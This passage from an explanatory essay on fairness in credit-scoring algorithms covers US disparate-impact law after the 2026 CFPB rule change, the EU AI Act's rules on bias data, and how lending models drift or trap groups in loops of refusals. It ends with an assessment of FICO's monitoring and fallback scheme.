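*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) goes further, arguing that fairer alternatives exist for nearly every algorithm with unequal effects and that the law should require companies to make reasonable efforts to find them. The first claim is more plausible for gaps in approval rates than for gaps in accuracy, given Blattner and Nelson's results for credit scores.

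### What American law now requires

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that the rule has unequal effects. The lender can then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity, so lenders search for such alternatives.

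The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, no longer recognizes these claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the general law against discrimination in lending. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the "effects test," which had been in the regulation since 1977. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Lenders may now use a neutral input that harms one group more than another, unless it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

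The dispute over the rule is mostly about statutory wording. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB argues that this covers only intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this phrase refers to effects and allowed disparate-impact claims under that act. Opponents of the rule point out that the court also allowed such claims under a section of that act that lacks the phrase. They also cite a 1976 Senate report saying courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that nearby language in the housing law implies liability for effects, that ECOA has nothing similar, and that the Senate report cannot outweigh the statute's text.

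The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA, and Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. NCLC, one of the organizations representing them, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

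Lenders would still be unwise to stop testing. The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests that the general ban on unfair business practices could also be used against discriminatory models. A court or regulator applying that ban asks whether a practice's benefits outweigh the harm to consumers, which could include asking whether a less harmful model was available.

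Outsiders will have less data for checking small-business loans for bias. A rule of May 1, 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the information that lenders must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims in employment since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when it ruled that an employer could not require a high school diploma if the requirement excluded Black applicants at a higher rate and was not necessary for the job. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue, but they may get less help from the government.

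### When a ban on group data blocks a correction

The law also limits the use of group membership in a model. Under Regulation B, age is the only protected characteristic that a credit score may include, and it may not count against older applicants. A lender therefore can't set a separate cutoff for each race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 likewise forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

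This can block a correction that would make a model both fairer and more accurate. Take the version of the lender with correct records, in which 60% of B's weak files repay but a model that can't use the group refuses them all:

| | Group not used | Group used |
|---|---|---|
| Weak files approved | None | All 500 in B |
| Good borrowers approved in A | 1,200 of 1,500 | 1,200 of 1,500 |
| Good borrowers approved in B | 400 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
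| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 900 |

If group B is a race, the law forbids the model in the last column. The lender's best legal option is to find a neutral input that explains the difference. In the earlier example with rent records, a rule that counted on-time rent payments in everyone's favor would approve 225 more of B's good borrowers, for a total of 625 out of 700. But the lender has to obtain those records, and if it can't compare the groups, it may not know that it needs them.

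Lenders can't ask most loan applicants about their race except to test their own compliance, and they can't use the information to judge creditworthiness. During the 2026 rulemaking, commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate which groups applicants belong to in order to check for bias. The CFPB declined to put this in the rule, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

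The law is less clear about reweighting and constrained training, which use group membership during training but not in decisions. The finished formula is neutral, but its designers meant it to help a group, and the new rule covers proxies designed to give an advantage as well as those designed to cause harm. The rule also removes an alternative, because for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special credit program.

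### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union is more willing to let developers use group data to find and correct bias. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, most systems that judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are classified as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

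The Act doesn't specify how much examination is enough. Ceccon and colleagues complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that this leaves developers uncertain about what the law requires. They also note that laws and standards treat representation as central. But a lender's records could be perfectly representative and still list half of B's repaid loans as defaults.

European privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other characteristics, but not to data on sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process this protected data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough for this. They must also restrict access to the protected data, not share it with other organizations,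 and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

These conditions suit methods that use a person's group only during training. Separate cutoffs for each group require that information for every decision, which the permission does not clearly cover. The duty to delete the data may also make later monitoring harder, because a lender that has deleted its records of applicants' ethnicity can't easily check whether the correction still works.

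The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for credit and hiring systems to December 2, 2027 at the latest. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to correct bias. A lender should confirm which start date now applies before making plans.

### How a fair model becomes unfair

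Approval tests cover one model, one set of applicants and one way of making decisions, and all of these can change. For example, the applicants changed at the lender's new branch, where fewer people in B had strong files.

Managers may also move the cutoff. Suppose a model gives strong files a score of 80% in A and 70% in B because of differences in income. With a cutoff of 50%, the lender approves strong files in both groups. If it raises the cutoff to 75% during a recession, it refuses everyone in B, even though the model is unchanged. The reviewer should test every cutoff the lender might plausibly use.

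Staff can introduce a gap between groups after the model has made its decisions. Suppose the model approves half of each group, but loan officers can overrule it. They approve 150 of the 1,500 people it refused in group A, but only 10 of the 500 it refused in group B. The final approval rates are 55% and 51%, although the rates in the model's log are equal. The CFPB's commentary on credit scoring acknowledges that discrimination could enter when staff use their own judgment alongside a score. Judgment can also help, as it apparently did in the child protection trial, so the lender should record the final decisions and compare them by group.

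### A loop of refusals

A model's decisions also affect the records used to train the next model. Suppose the lender releases its original model, which refuses everyone in B because only 200 of B's 500 strong files show repayment. The clerks then stop making mistakes, so every new record is correct. Each year another 500 people from B with strong files apply, 400 of whom would repay, and the lender retrains the model on all its records.

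The result depends on what the lender does about people it refuses:

| Recorded repayment rate, B's strong files | Refused people left out | Refused people counted as defaults | 100 trial loans a year, other refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After one year | 40% | 20% | 47% |
| After two years | 40% | 13% | 51% |

If the lender leaves refused people out, it never learns anything new about B, so it never corrects the old mistake. If it counts them as defaults, it uses each year's refusals as evidence for refusing people the next year. After two years, the records show 200 repayments among 1,500 people, although the clerks made no errors after the release.

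In the last column, the lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants a year regardless of the model's prediction, and 80 of them repay. After two years, 40 of these trial loans have defaulted, but 360 of the 700 people in the records have repaid, which is just enough for the model to start approving B's strong files. If the lender also counted the other 400 applicants a year as defaults, the recorded repayment rate would fall to 24% and the model would not approve them.

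The loop would work the same way without a group column if the model had a near-perfect proxy for B. It would be hard to notice from ordinary business results, because the people in A who receive loans would keep repaying as expected.

### Zoldi's alarms and fallback model

In the CXOTalk interview, Zoldi says that FICO checks for such changes by applying exactly the same measurements in production as at approval. At approval, the company compares how a model's latent features respond to people in different groups and sets a limit on the difference. If a feature's distribution later moves too far from what developers saw during approval, the system raises an alarm. FICO's post on ethical AI adds a check on groups of features that normally become active together, since a change in the pattern may mean that the model no longer suits the people it is used on.

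The lender decides in advance how large a change it will tolerate. If the change exceeds that limit, the lender switches to a simpler model that it understands better and has kept ready. Zoldi calls this "humble AI". FICO records the approval tests, the limits and the names of the people responsible on a blockchain, a ledger designed so that nobody can alter earlier entries. The record makes it harder to lower a standard quietly after a model has failed, but it isn't evidence that the standard was right.

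Any such plan would improve on common practice. Zoldi cites a survey by FICO and Corinium in which only 20% of leading organizations monitored their models. His scheme should also catch some real problems. At the lender's new branch, the share of B's applicants with strong files fell from 50% to 30%, so a latent feature based on file strength would be active for far fewer of them and would trigger an alarm.

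But the lender can compare groups only if it knows which applicants belong to each. If it watches all applicants together, and B still makes up a quarter of them, the same change lowers the overall share with strong files by only 5 points, from 50% to 45%. A moderate change in a small group could also take months to confirm. With 100 applicants from B a month, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 10 points.

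Other failures would leave the latent features unchanged:

- **Wrong labels:** If the records were wrong at approval, the alarm compares the model with a faulty starting point. A model that refuses everyone in B can keep doing so without any change in its features.
- **A new relationship between inputs and repayment:** Suppose B's weak files begin to repay 60% of the time instead of 20%. The applicants look the same as before, so no alarm sounds, and the lender doesn't see the improvement because it refuses them.
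- **Decisions outside the model:** Moving the cutoff or overruling the score changes who gets a loan but not how the latent features respond.
- **The loop of refusals:** As long as similar people keep applying, their features look normal, even if the lender never approves anyone in B.

The fallback model may be no fairer. If the lender trained it on the same records, it may have learned the same wrong labels, and a simpler model is more likely to apply one rule to groups that need different ones. The reviewer should run the same fairness tests on the fallback before release, because there would be little time to do so after an alarm. Neither of Zoldi's accounts reports how often the alarms have caught an unfair model or whether the fallback was fairer.

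A lender could detect much of what the scheme misses by also watching results. Regulation B requires lenders that use age in a credit score to check periodically that the score still predicts repayment. It suggests comparing default rates at each score level, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those used to validate the system, but it doesn't call for results by group. A lender that compared default rates within each group, and made a few trial loans to people it would normally refuse, could discover that B's applicants with weak files had started to repay.
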